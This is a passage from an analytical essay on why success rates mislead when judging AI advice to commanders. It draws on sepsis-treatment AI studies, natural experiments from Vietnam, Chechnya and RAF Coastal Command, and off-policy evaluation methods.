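An officer who has already decided to attack from the north will readily follow software that recommends it. If the attack works, it counts as a success for the software. But Y(followed) and Y(not followed) are the same here, because the officer would have attacked from the north either way. If 240 of the 300 followed plans were like this, the advice could have changed at most 60 results, and the 90% success rate would mostly measure the officers' own judgement.

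Doctors can often make the same decisions an AI would recommend without seeing its advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) ran an AI over the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The doctors had never seen the AI's recommendations, but their decisions matched them 67.6% of the time on fluids and 90.5% of the time on vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Counting every match as advice followed would credit the AI with thousands of decisions it had no part in.

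Agreement is lower in difficult cases. The same researchers gave 228 critical-care doctors up to six complex cases on paper. Doctors chose the plan the AI would have recommended 8.0% of the time without its advice and 26.8% of the time when shown that plan as a single recommendation. So roughly three in ten of the decisions that matched the recommendation would presumably have been the same without it.

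Advice also tends to matter least in the cases where people are most likely to agree with it. Existing guidelines settle many straightforward sepsis cases, so doctors need little help with them. In the old records, the AI's recommendations looked better than the doctors' decisions overall. But for patients with many abnormal signs, and for those whose possible treatments varied widely, the AI's advantage shrank significantly and may have become a disadvantage. An overall success rate would hide this, even though doctors most want advice in complex cases, and the same could easily be true of commanders.

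### Plans that nobody tried

The earlier example included 300 plans that commanders rejected, and nobody knows how those would have turned out. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective-labels problem in 2017, using bail as their main example. If a judge releases a defendant, the court finds out whether he commits a crime. If the judge keeps him in jail, nobody learns what he would have done, so nobody can tell whether an algorithm that would have released him was right. The judge may also have had reasons not in the file, such as how the defendant behaved in court.

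A record of outcomes doesn't show how rejected military plans would have turned out. This makes it especially hard to compare software with officers, because the cases where they disagree would show which is better, and in those cases the software's plan usually goes untried. If officers overrule the software 300 times and fail in 100 of those operations, its defenders will say that its plans would have worked. They may be right, but the record doesn't support them because those plans were never tried.

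Software that learns from such a record can also make odd recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues trained a system on hospital data and found that it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The data contained almost nobody that sick who went untreated, so the system rated a rarely tried option as possibly better than treatments with known bad results. As Gottesman and colleagues put it, "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried". Planning software trained on the records of costly assaults might likewise recommend a manoeuvre simply because no one has ever failed at it.

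### Plans that officers repair

Officers rarely carry out the software's plan exactly, and their changes can improve it a great deal. In the experiment with 228 doctors, a panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Doctors who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. When the recommendation was poor, many moved to a neighbouring dose, and these doses were optimal far more often than choices further away.

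Counting a neighbouring dose as advice followed would credit the AI with the doctors' corrections, while counting only exact matches would miss any indirect help. Seven doctors wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and one said it felt like having someone watch over them. Bad advice can apparently do some good by prompting doctors to reconsider. Doctors chose optimal treatments 47.1% of the time without the AI and 56.3% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the size of any benefit is unclear. These figures also come from experts' ratings of decisions made on paper, which did not affect any patient's treatment.

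Even if a military log records how the commander changed the AI's plan, the successful outcome came from the changed plan. If a battalion takes its hill after the commander moves the main attack 500 metres east, nobody knows whether the AI's original plan would have worked.

### Operations that change the next one

The potential outcomes above assumed that each situation stands alone, but in a campaign, one operation changes the conditions for the next. If Monday's strike follows the software's advice and destroys an air defence battery, Tuesday's aircraft are safer whatever plan their commander uses. Tuesday's success may then be credited to the commander's own planning, although the software's advice made it possible. The software's advice can also make later operations more dangerous. If it keeps recommending the same kind of route and the enemy notices, the first few convoys get through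 but later ones run into ambushes, including those whose commanders chose the route without following the software.

Time is therefore another confounder. The strikes on Iran's air defences presumably made flying there safer in the sixth week than on the first day. If staff relied on Maven more as the campaign went on, its record would have improved even if its advice stayed the same.

Results also influence which advice people follow next. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending a carrier and attacking the enemy's, with one AI adviser for defence and another for attack. They made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and got a score at the end. The timing of the defence affected the score most. After a bad game, though,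 players often left their defence alone and launched their attacks later, changing a decision that had less effect on the score.

This small experiment with video game players provides only modest evidence about trained officers. But real commanders face longer delays between decisions and outcomes, and many more possible causes for each outcome. If they lose confidence in the wrong adviser after a defeat, the next month's record will contain fewer of its recommendations, for reasons unrelated to their quality.

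### Good decisions that end badly

A plan with an 80% chance of success fails one time in five. If the only alternative has a 60% chance, choosing the first plan is the right decision even when it fails. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of sepsis care, makes the related point that some treatment decisions are better than others in ways the doctor may not be able to know at the time.

Baron and Hershey showed in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that people rate the same decision differently depending on how it turned out. In one of their cases, a surgeon who knew the odds decided whether to operate on a patient. Participants read the same facts and odds, but rated the decision more highly when they learned that the patient had survived than when they learned that he had died.

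Over several hundred operations, good and bad luck mostly even out in the success rate. Luck matters much more when people judge from a few cases. Suppose that 50 commanders each try software whose plans work 80% of the time. On average, two of them will see their first two operations fail and may well never use it again. If the plans worked only half the time, 12 or 13 would see two successes in a row and might recommend the software.

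### The AI Clinician

The closest civilian parallel to a military success rate comes from intensive care. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors but disagree about how much of each to give. Like a commander, a doctor has to act on incomplete information, often quickly, and may not learn the result for days.

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes software that recommends these doses. The researchers developed it on 17,083 admissions to intensive care at an American teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. For each four-hour block of a patient's stay, the software used 48 measurements to sort the patient into one of 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns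 which actions lead to the greatest reward, in this case the patient's survival.

None of the doctors in these records had seen the software's advice. The researchers ran the software on the old records and compared its recommended doses with those the doctors had given. The two were very close 58% of the time for vasopressors and about 36% of the time for fluids. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the software's recommendations and rose as the gap widened in either direction. On a scale from −100 to 100, the researchers estimated the value of the software's choices at 84.5 and that of the doctors' at 56.9.

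Imperial College London, where several of the researchers worked, publicised the result. Wighton's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reported that the AI had matched or beaten the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. Aldo Faisal, one of the senior researchers, said that patients had a better chance of survival when the doctor's decision matched the AI's recommendation. This was true of the records, but the matching doses may not have been why those patients survived. Doctors may have tended to give matching doses to patients who were going to survive anyway.

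### The same curve from random advice

A few months before the AI Clinician came out, Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's creators (Komorowski, Celi and Faisal), tested this kind of evidence. They trained a similar system on 19,275 sepsis patients from the same hospital database and plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses. The curve was U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the doses matched, which seemed to show that the system's advice was good.

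They then drew the same plot for two terrible advisers, one that recommended random doses and one that recommended no treatment for anyone. Both produced the same U shape, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable.

The reason is clearest for the adviser that never treats anyone. It always recommends zero, so the gap is the dose the doctor gave. Doctors give larger doses to sicker patients, and sicker patients die more often, so mortality is lowest where the gap is zero. Those patients survived because they needed no treatment, not because their doctors followed the advice to give none. The other two advisers produced similar curves because most of the doses they could recommend were tiny compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so the gap again mostly measured how much treatment the patient had received.

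The estimates of 84.5 and 56.9 came from a more sophisticated method, importance sampling, which gives the most weight to past cases in which the doctor did what the software would have done. The method becomes unreliable when such cases are scarce. In the test by Gottesman and colleagues, an average of only 25 of 3,855 patients received treatment that matched the system's recommendations throughout. These patients were also unusual, staying in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks when the normal stay was 13. In one version of the analysis, never treating anyone appeared to be better than every other policy, including the doctors' own.

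Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found the same warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 versions of the model that its creators had built, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors' actual treatment. Jeter and colleagues argued that the scoring method barely tests the software on hard cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but the case has almost no weight in the software's score if the software would have chosen a different treatment. They also noted that the mortality curves don't account for how ill patients were to begin with.

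Their other evidence was alarming but weaker, because it came from one patient and a different model. They rebuilt the system with data from 5,366 patients and showed one whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their version suggested no treatment.

### The reply, and what came after it

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that they had offered only a proof of concept, that the software was far from ready to recommend doses for real patients, and that their original paper had called for clinical trials. They objected, fairly, that Jeter and colleagues had used a much smaller group of patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and had drawn conclusions from a single case.

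They agreed that the method evaluates a no-drug policy using only the healthiest patients. They denied that this explained the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors more often than the doctors did. If its score had come from healthy, untreated patients, they argued, it would have recommended doing nothing. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the software had learned to avoid treatment. It is a less convincing defence of the score, because a policy that recommends treatment can still benefit from an unusual set of matching patients.

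They also conceded a flaw in the mortality curves. The curves used each patient's average gap, so a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little would count as a perfect match. Their new plots add up the gaps without letting them cancel. This fixes the averaging but does not by itself account for sicker patients getting larger doses. It might even worsen this problem, because patients who need treatment for longer have more time to build up a gap.

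So the record establishes neither that the AI Clinician's advice would save lives nor that it is bad. Still, the inference has persisted. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports lower mortality where doctors' doses were close to those of a newer model, and takes this to suggest that patients would do better if doctors followed the model's advice.

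A computer simulation can show how far such estimates might be from the truth, because the researcher can run the same patient twice. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag simulated sepsis patients and had a program learn a treatment policy without seeing the patients' glucose levels or whether they had diabetes. The policy scored well on the standard retrospective methods but performed poorly when applied to the simulated patients. The simulation was simple, but real records often lack the kind of information that was hidden from the program.

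Testing the AI Clinician on real wards has gone slowly. Its developers first showed off-duty doctors its recommendations for batches of patient data, so the software could not affect anyone's care. The next study would put it at the bedside in four British intensive care units, in preparation for a large randomised trial. It would record whether the software works in real time and whether doctors say they would change their prescriptions. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry, gives a target of 64 participants and lists the study as not yet recruiting, though that may be out of date. A protocol from Imperial, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, also aims to confirm technical reliability. No randomised result for the AI Clinician appears to be public, and *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review from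 June 2026, still says that such systems need prospective evaluation before hospitals deploy them.

Even a prospective study has this problem if users decide which advice to follow. TREWS, a system that warns hospital staff of possible sepsis, was tested across more than 590,000 patient encounters. According to the 2025 review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The alerts may well have saved lives, but clinicians chose which ones to act on, and patients whose alerts went unanswered may have differed in other ways, such as being on an overstretched ward.

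In a randomised trial of another sepsis tool, reported by Clinical Trials Arena, 82.9% of physicians complied with a standard treatment protocol when they had the AI, compared with 70.1% without it. The tool had no significant effect on the number of patients who died within 30 days. The trial had only 301 patients and could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it shows that people can follow good procedure more often without any detectable change in the outcome.

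### From the hospital to the battlefield

Before an armed force credits the software for a high success rate among operations that matched its plans, an analyst could apply a deliberately foolish rule to the same log, such as choosing a plan at random from those the staff considered. If operations that happened to match the foolish rule also succeeded unusually often, the high success rate probably reflects how easy the situations were. If they did not, that still would not prove the advice is good, since the software might be picking out easy cases in a subtler way.

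Military analysts would also run out of matching cases sooner than medical researchers. The AI Clinician had only 25 options every four hours, yet when Gottesman and colleagues tested a similar system, its choices matched the doctors' throughout for fewer than 1% of patients. Battalion plans aren't chosen from a short list, and any two will differ in some respect, so someone has to decide which differences matter before counting matches.

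A military record could be better than the AI Clinician's in one way. The doctors never saw its advice, so the study could not show how they would have used it. Commanders do see Maven's recommendations, and a good log would record what they did with them. The record would therefore reflect automation bias, officers' corrections and other ways people behave when they use the software under pressure.

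In most respects, it is harder to estimate what would have happened without the AI's advice in war than in medicine. Hospitals take the same measurements from thousands of patients and know almost for certain who died. One patient's treatment also rarely alters the next patient's illness. An enemy, unlike an infection, studies its opponent's methods and changes tactics in response, so a baseline measured in the spring may be wrong by the autumn.

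Acting on a military forecast can also make it come true. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, describe past medical outcomes as shaped by earlier decisions, and ask whether some apparent self-fulfilling prophecies are cases of doctors correctly recognising that a patient is dying. Suppose software rates a hilltop position as lost, the commander sends his reserves elsewhere, and the position falls that night. The record shows an accurate forecast and a sensible decision, but the reserves might have held the hill.

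The size and direction of the error in a military record depend on when commanders use the software, so the hospital studies can't establish either one. Maven's record will look too good if staff in the Iran campaign followed it more readily against fixed buildings, which are easier to hit than moving launchers, and too bad if they relied on it mainly for the launchers.

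## Which study designs could measure the effect of the advice in war?

Officers' choices about when to rely on the software can distort its record, so a study needs something other than their judgement to determine which operations get the advice. A lottery is the best way to do this. The other designs below need stronger assumptions, which are hard to meet in a war.

### A lottery for access

An armed force could randomise access to the software without randomising the strikes themselves. It could draw lots to decide which headquarters staffs get the software, or on which shifts a targeting cell may use it. Officers would still choose the plans they thought best. Because only chance decides who has the software, the results of the staffs without it show roughly how well the others would have done without it.

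Suppose each group carries out 1,000 operations. The staffs with access succeed in 740 (74%) and the staffs without it in 700 (70%), so access raised the success rate by 4 percentage points. This figure is useful to a general deciding whether to buy the software. It covers every operation, including those in which officers ignored the advice.

The effect was larger in the cases where the software changed what people did. Suppose it also runs unseen for the staffs without access, so that an analyst knows what it would have told them. Staffs with access carry out the AI's plan in 70% of cases. Staffs without access carry out the same plan in 20% of cases, because they think of it themselves. There are then three kinds of case:

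| What the staff would do | Share of cases | Plan with access | Plan without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the AI's plan anyway | 20% | AI's | AI's |
| Choose it only if the software shows it | 50% | AI's | Staff's own |
| Reject it anyway | 30% | Staff's own | Staff's own |

In the top and bottom rows, access makes no difference to the plan, so it should make no difference to the success rate. The whole gain of 4 points must come from the middle row, which is half of the cases:

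effect where the tool changed the choice = (74% − 70%) / (70% − 20%) = 4 / 0.5 = 8 points

In other words, the software changed 500 plans and produced 40 extra successes.

The 8-point figure, unlike the 4-point figure, depends on the assumption that access affects the outcome only by changing the plan. But some of the doctors who saw AI advice on sepsis said it made them think harder, and a staff that saves two hours of map work may spend them checking the fuel. If so, part of the gain came from cases where the plan stayed the same, and 8 points is too high. The calculation also assumes that no officer rejects a plan he would otherwise have chosen just because a machine proposed it.

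Both figures are valid only if one staff's operations don't affect another's, and in war they often do. If a brigade with the software destroys the artillery that was shelling a neighbour without it, the neighbour does better too, and the gap between them shrinks even though the software worked. If the brigade acts so quickly that it takes all the shared drones, its neighbour does worse and the gap overstates the benefit. Randomising larger, more distant units could reduce this interference, but an army has few of them, and ten corps can easily differ by luck. Randomising by shift gives many more draws, but the day shift often finds the targets that the night shift strikes, so the software's effect on one shift can carry over to the next.

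A tool that seldom changes people's decisions is also hard to test. In the randomised sepsis trial described earlier, the AI raised compliance with the treatment protocol by about 13 percentage points. Even if compliance saved 8 of every 100 patients whose treatment followed the protocol only because of the AI, overall mortality would have fallen by only about 1 percentage point. A trial of 301 patients had almost no chance of detecting a difference that small.

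The ethical objection to random assignment is that it denies some soldiers a tool that might save their lives, or exposes some civilians to one that might kill them. Dell and Querubin (2017) call random allocation of military force "unfeasible and unethical" in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, a study of the Vietnam War. In a summary for VoxEU, they say the same of randomly assigning drone strikes. They also think random assignment would be uninformative, since armed forces send their resources where they expect them to work best, and no commander needs to know the average effect of bombing random villages.

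These are good reasons not to randomise strikes. They are much weaker reasons not to randomise access to the tool, because an officer would still have to judge that each strike is right. The remaining objection is that some units would have the tool and others would not, but staggered fielding already has this result. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), an official British history, observes that nobody could ever fit new equipment to an entire force at once. Maven's users roughly doubled between January and September 2026, so tens of thousands of people got it months after others did. If the Pentagon had drawn lots for places in the queue, it would have had a trial without lengthening the average wait.

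This reply seems right. If one sector plainly needs the software more, commanders can give it to that sector first and draw lots among the rest. But people who think the software is too dangerous to field at all will still object, because a trial would use it on real people.

### A rounding rule in Vietnam

In a natural experiment, chance or something close to it has already assigned treatments as a lottery would. Dell and Querubin found one, created by an algorithm, in the American bombing of South Vietnam.

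The United States and South Vietnam began rating the security of hamlets in 1967. At first, American advisers gave each hamlet a letter grade based on their impressions, but two studies found that the grades did not always match actual conditions. The Americans then hired a consulting firm to design a more objective system. From July 1969, advisers and their subordinates answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy.

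The designers sorted most of the questions into 19 groups. For each group, the computer started by treating five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely for the hamlet. After each answer, it updated the probabilities using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. An A was worth five points, a B four, and so on down to one for an E. The computer weighted the points by these probabilities and rounded the average to the nearest whole number. A hamlet with a 49% chance of being an A and a 51% chance of being a B averaged 4.49 and got a B, while one with those chances reversed averaged 4.51 and got an A. Fixed rules then combined the rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade for the hamlet.

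The details were fairly arbitrary. For one group of questions, the designers asked officers in the field how likely each answer was in a secure or an insecure hamlet. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme replies and averaged the rest.

Air force planners saw only the final grade, and the computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin rebuilt them decades later. They found the tables of probabilities in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington, and the answers on computer tapes that had survived because of a subpoena in a lawsuit involving IBM. They could then compare very similar hamlets that got different grades because their scores fell just above or just below a threshold.

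Planners considered the grade, among other things, when they scheduled the week's bombing, and it affected how often places were hit. In the next quarter, the share of months in which air or artillery fire struck near homes was 5.4 percentage points higher just below a threshold than just above it, compared with an average share of 28%. Over the rest of the American war, the difference was 4.4 points and the average was 26%.

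Before they were graded, the two groups were similar on most measures, including how often they were bombed. The grade had no noticeable effect on where ground troops went. The most convincing check comes from a 1969 pilot, in which the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to planners. Whether a hamlet fell just above or just below a threshold that year had no detectable effect on later bombing. So the grade itself led to the extra bombing, not some other feature of hamlets just below a threshold.

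The rest of the calculation is like the one for the lottery. Dell and Querubin's estimates imply that hamlets just below a threshold were roughly 4.5 points more likely to have an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad in a given quarter over the rest of the war. Dividing by the 4.4-point difference in bombing, then multiplying by the average level of 26%, gives

(4.5 / 4.4) × 26 ≈ 27 points

which is their estimate of what average bombing did compared with none. Since only 38% of hamlets had such a squad on average, this is a huge effect. They also found that bombing made the Viet Cong's political branch 25 points more likely to be active and raised the chance of a Viet Cong attack in a given month by 9 points. Local governments became 25 points less likely to collect taxes, and access to primary school fell by 16 points. The bombing was supposed to weaken the insurgency and strengthen the state,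 but where the grade led to more of it, it apparently did the opposite.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The published margin of error for the 27-point effect runs from about 5 to about 49 points, and the rise in attacks falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison also extrapolates from a 4.4-point difference in bombing to one almost six times as large, which assumes that each additional month of bombing did about as much damage as the last. Ordinary correlations between bombing and later insurgency gave similar estimates, but nobody could have known that without a better design to compare them with. Dell and Querubin suggest that the biases in those correlations may have cancelled out.

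The result also holds only near the thresholds. Planners would have bombed a hamlet that they knew contained a Viet Cong headquarters, whatever its grade, so such hamlets contribute nothing to the estimate. The chance of being hit in a given month rose from about 5% to about 10% at the line between A and B, but it was about 50% on both sides of the line between C and D, so the grade made no visible difference there. The study is therefore good evidence that bombing villages on limited intelligence backfired, but it provides much less evidence about strikes on targets that planners already knew a lot about.

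A security score also differs from a recommended plan because it described a place without proposing to bomb it. Planners combined the score with other information, such as where friendly battalions were and how the enemy was moving. The study measures the effect of the extra bombing, but it can't show whether planners did better with the rating system than they would have without it.

Still, decision-support software could create similar thresholds. Suppose it shows staff a plan only if it forecasts at least an 80% chance of success. Analysts could compare operations where the best plan scored 80.1%, and was shown, with those where it scored 79.9%. The software would have to save the exact scores and hide them from the staff, who might otherwise adjust the inputs until the plan appeared. The results would apply only to plans that score near 80%, and the advice could matter more or less for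 other plans.

Vietnam also shows how advice can seem correct because of the effects of following it. Bombing made hamlets less secure, which lowered their scores in the next quarter and made further bombing more likely. An official who checked the scores against later events would have found that low-scoring hamlets did tend to be dangerous, and might have concluded that the system was working well.

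Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between a region under the US Marines and one under the US Army. The Marines placed small units in villages and paid for development, while the Army relied on firepower. The Viet Cong attacked hamlets just inside the Marines' region less often, and people there had more favourable views of the Americans. Analysts could compare neighbouring commands in the same way if only one of them had Maven. But Dell and Querubin cannot rule out that other differences between the two services affected the results, and two neighbouring commands would also have different generals.

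### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied another natural experiment and got the opposite result. He examined 159 Russian artillery strikes on populated places in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. About 71% came from a base at Shali, where doctrine called for firing at random intervals to make movement dangerous. The rest came from the main base at Khankala, and Lyall attributes them mostly to drunkenness and accidents. The strikes hit 73 of the 147 settlements within range at least once.

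For each strike, he paired the shelled village with a similar one that the Russians had not shelled, and counted insurgent attacks in both for 90 days before and after.

| | Attacks before | Attacks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Similar villages, not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

Attacks fell by 0.51 more in the shelled villages than in the unshelled ones, a difference equal to 24% of the earlier level of attacks. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the change in the unshelled villages to estimate what would have happened in the shelled villages without the shelling. It assumes that attacks in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

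The study's weak point is its assumption that the Russians chose the villages at random. A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva doubts that they did. Even if the timing was random, the gunners could have aimed at villages they had reasons to dislike. Lyall concedes that they may have had private information about particular villages, so he matched the pairs on earlier insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps, and on traits such as population and altitude. This matching helps, but it can't correct for unrecorded reasons for choosing a village.

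In *Random or Retributive?*, Siroky accepts that earlier research found fewer attacks in the targeted places in the short run, but argues that this does not make the violence effective, because timing and location matter too. A man whose brother died in the shelling might take revenge five months later, or in the next valley, and the 90-day count for his own village would miss it. Lyall replies in part that Chechen rebels were mostly organised by village and rarely raided elsewhere, and he describes the 90 days as a compromise. The amount of violence may also matter. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace* describes later work by Zhukov, using Chechen data up to 2012, which suggests that a government does worst when it uses some repression but not enough.

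The studies of Vietnam and Chechnya may both be right, because they cover different weapons and different insurgencies, and one follows hamlets until the American withdrawal while the other stops after three months. A measured effect of AI advice might not hold in the next war, or even in the next season. The strikes Lyall studied killed at least 265 people, so even if the shelling reduced attacks, that alone would hardly make it a success.

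### Depth charges before and after

Some military actions are frequent and similar enough that comparing results before and after a change can be informative. The classic example is the operational research done by scientists at RAF Coastal Command, whose aircraft hunted German submarines during the Second World War. In an early American textbook on the subject, Morse and Kimball (1950) describe its purpose as giving those in charge a quantitative basis for their decisions. The book has a chapter on operational experiments with equipment and tactics.

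Up to August 1941, only about 1% of air attacks on U-boats had definitely sunk one, and about 2.5% had probably sunk one, according to the Air Ministry history. The crews' main weapon was the depth charge, a bomb that explodes underwater, and they usually set it to go off at 100 or 150 feet. According to Lancaster University's account of the research, this was roughly how deep a U-boat could get if it dived as soon as it saw the aircraft.

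The scientists studied the attack reports and found a flaw in this reasoning. In about 40% of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. A depth charge was lethal only within about 15 to 20 feet, so one that exploded at 100 feet could not sink a U-boat on the surface. It could sink one that had dived deep, but by then the attacking crew no longer knew where to aim.

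The scientists pressed for a much shallower depth-charge setting. Crews were using 50 feet by the end of 1941 and 25 feet by the summer of 1942. In the second half of 1942, 7% of attacks sank a U-boat, according to Lancaster University. The Air Ministry history reports that the lethality of attacks on visible U-boats rose from 2 or 3% in 1941 to about 40% in 1944.

We can't tell from Coastal Command's overall figures how much of the improvement came from the depth setting, because other things changed around the same time. Depth charges with a more powerful explosive, Torpex, arrived in April 1942, three months before a trigger that could work at 25 feet. The scientists calculated that lethality grows with the cube of the lethal radius, so a radius 20% larger would raise it by about 75% (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). A better bombsight came into use in mid-1943. HistoryNet, describing the American version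 of the story, claims that the change to 25 feet instantly made attacks five times as effective, but Coastal Command's figures can't support a similar claim. Nor did the success rate rise from 1% to 40%, because the first figure covers all attacks and the second only those on visible U-boats.

But the case for the shallower setting rests on physics as well as the dates. A bomb with a lethal radius of 20 feet can't sink a U-boat 100 feet above it, whatever else changed that year. A before-and-after comparison is much more convincing when there is an independent reason to expect the effect, and it can be hard to interpret without one. The scientists also had the undersides and sides of the aircraft painted white to make them harder to see against the sky, and aircrews caught more U-boats on the surface. Walton, who has written a history of this research, notes that U-boat crews were less well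 trained by then, which may also have contributed.

The scientists could correct for some changes. More sightings in a month might mean better searching, or just more U-boats. They therefore used a simple equation:

sightings = hours flown × speed × effective search width × U-boats on the surface per square mile

If aircraft fly 1,000 hours at 120 miles an hour, effectively search a strip 5 miles wide, and there is one surfaced U-boat per 20,000 square miles, they should make 30 sightings. If they make 60 the next month with the same flying, but the number of U-boats has also doubled, the search has not improved. This comparison worked in the Bay of Biscay because the Admiralty could estimate fairly well how many U-boats were crossing. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many chances to succeed a commander had in a given month.

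The equation could also show when the enemy had adapted. From May to early August 1943, patrols in the Bay sank 28 U-boats. On August 5, the U-boats went back to crossing underwater by day. In the rest of that month 32 crossed without loss, and in October only one of the 70 that crossed was lost. An analyst who knew nothing about the German change could have blamed the drop in sinkings on whatever the British had introduced in August.

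Because new equipment arrived gradually, the scientists could also compare aircraft that had a new radar with aircraft that did not, in the same months and against the same enemy. This is more reliable than comparing one year with another, but the comparison is still biased if the best crews get the radar first.

This design suits AI advice that, like a depth setting, is used many times in similar situations. Maven's choice of munition for a given kind of target might qualify, since US forces hit hundreds of targets a day in Iran and an analyst could examine what happened when the recommended munition changed. Advice on a battalion attack on a hill would not qualify, because such attacks are too rare and too varied. The analyst would also need the date of every change to the software and to the intelligence it uses, since the two are sometimes updated together.

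### Reweighting the log

Without a lottery, threshold or clear change, an analyst can still use the log of what the software recommended and what commanders did to try to estimate what would have happened if commanders had always followed the advice. This is called off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and the method is "off-policy" because the records come from people who were following a different rule.

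The simplest method compensates for commanders following the advice more often in some situations than in others. Let F be 1 if the commander followed the advice and 0 if not, Y be 1 if the operation succeeded and 0 if not, and p be the probability that a commander would follow the advice in a situation of that kind. For n recorded situations, the inverse-propensity estimate of the success rate under the advice is

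(1/n) × sum of (F × Y / p)

Each success that came after following the advice gets more weight if following it was unusual in that situation. This weighting is the single-decision version of the importance sampling used to score the AI Clinician.

The earlier example of harmful advice shows how it works. Commanders followed the advice in 90 of 100 easy situations, with 81 successes, and in 20 of 100 hard ones, with 9 successes. The raw success rate with the advice was 81.8%. The estimate is

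(81 / 0.9 + 9 / 0.2) / 200 = (90 + 45) / 200 = 67.5%

This is correct, because always following the advice would have produced 135 successes in 200 cases, or 67.5%. The same method gives 72.5% when applied to the cases where commanders did not follow the advice, so the estimates correctly show that following it lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points.

A doubly robust estimate adds a second line of defence, a model that predicts the chance of success with the advice in each situation. Call this prediction m. The estimate is

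(1/n) × sum of (m + F × (Y − m) / p)

The model provides a first guess, and the second term corrects it using the cases where commanders did follow the advice. Suppose the model is poor and predicts 80% for every situation. The commanders had 9 more successes than predicted in the easy cases and 7 fewer in the hard ones, so the correction is

(9 / 0.9 − 7 / 0.2) / 200 = −12.5 points

which brings 80% down to the correct 67.5%. If the model is right but p is wrong, the errors to correct average zero and the answer is again 67.5%. The analyst needs to get only one of the two right, which is where the name comes from.

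Neither estimate can correct for missing information. Using the staff's unreliable labels from the earlier example, an analyst would estimate a success rate of about 78% with the harmful advice and 58% without it. The doubly robust version would be no more accurate, because its model would rely on the same labels.

Both methods also need overlap: in every kind of situation, commanders must sometimes follow the advice and sometimes not. If they never follow it for night river crossings, p is zero and the log has no data on how crossings that follow the advice would go. If they follow it one time in 50, each crossing that follows the advice counts as 50, and one lucky success can distort the result.

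Overlap disappears quickly when an operation involves a series of decisions. Suppose the software gives advice at each of ten steps and the commander has a 50% chance of following it each time. The chance that he follows it throughout is

0.5 × 0.5 × … × 0.5 (ten times) = 1/1,024

In a log of 10,000 such operations, commanders would have followed the AI at every step in only about ten, and the analyst would have to count each of those as 1,024 operations. Changing one of the ten from a failure to a success would raise the estimated success rate by about 10 percentage points. If commanders follow each step 90% of the time, they follow the AI throughout in about 35% of operations, which gives the analyst far more data on its full policy. But they then ignore it throughout in almost none, so the analyst can't estimate the baseline success rate without the AI's advice.

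An armed force could make its logs much more useful by having the software randomize which of two plans it shows first when it rates them almost equally, and record the odds. The analyst would then know the exact probability of each order, and no commander's unrecorded hunch could have influenced it. Many officers would presumably accept this more readily than a lottery for access to the tool, since either plan would have been a reasonable choice.

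### Advice that nobody sees

The safest design is to run the software silently. It receives the same information as the staff and records its recommendation, but nobody sees the recommendation until the operation is over. Bad advice therefore can't hurt anyone, and the commander can't change his plan to match the recommendation.

Suppose the software makes recommendations for 300 operations, but the commander doesn't see them. In 200 operations it recommends nearly the same plan as the commander's, and 170 of those succeed. In the other 100 it recommends a different plan, and the commander's plan succeeds in 60. The software agreed with the commander 67% of the time, and 85% of the operations where they agreed succeeded. But showing the advice could have made a difference only in the 100 operations where they disagreed. The software's plans were never tried in those, so they might have succeeded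 80 times or 40.

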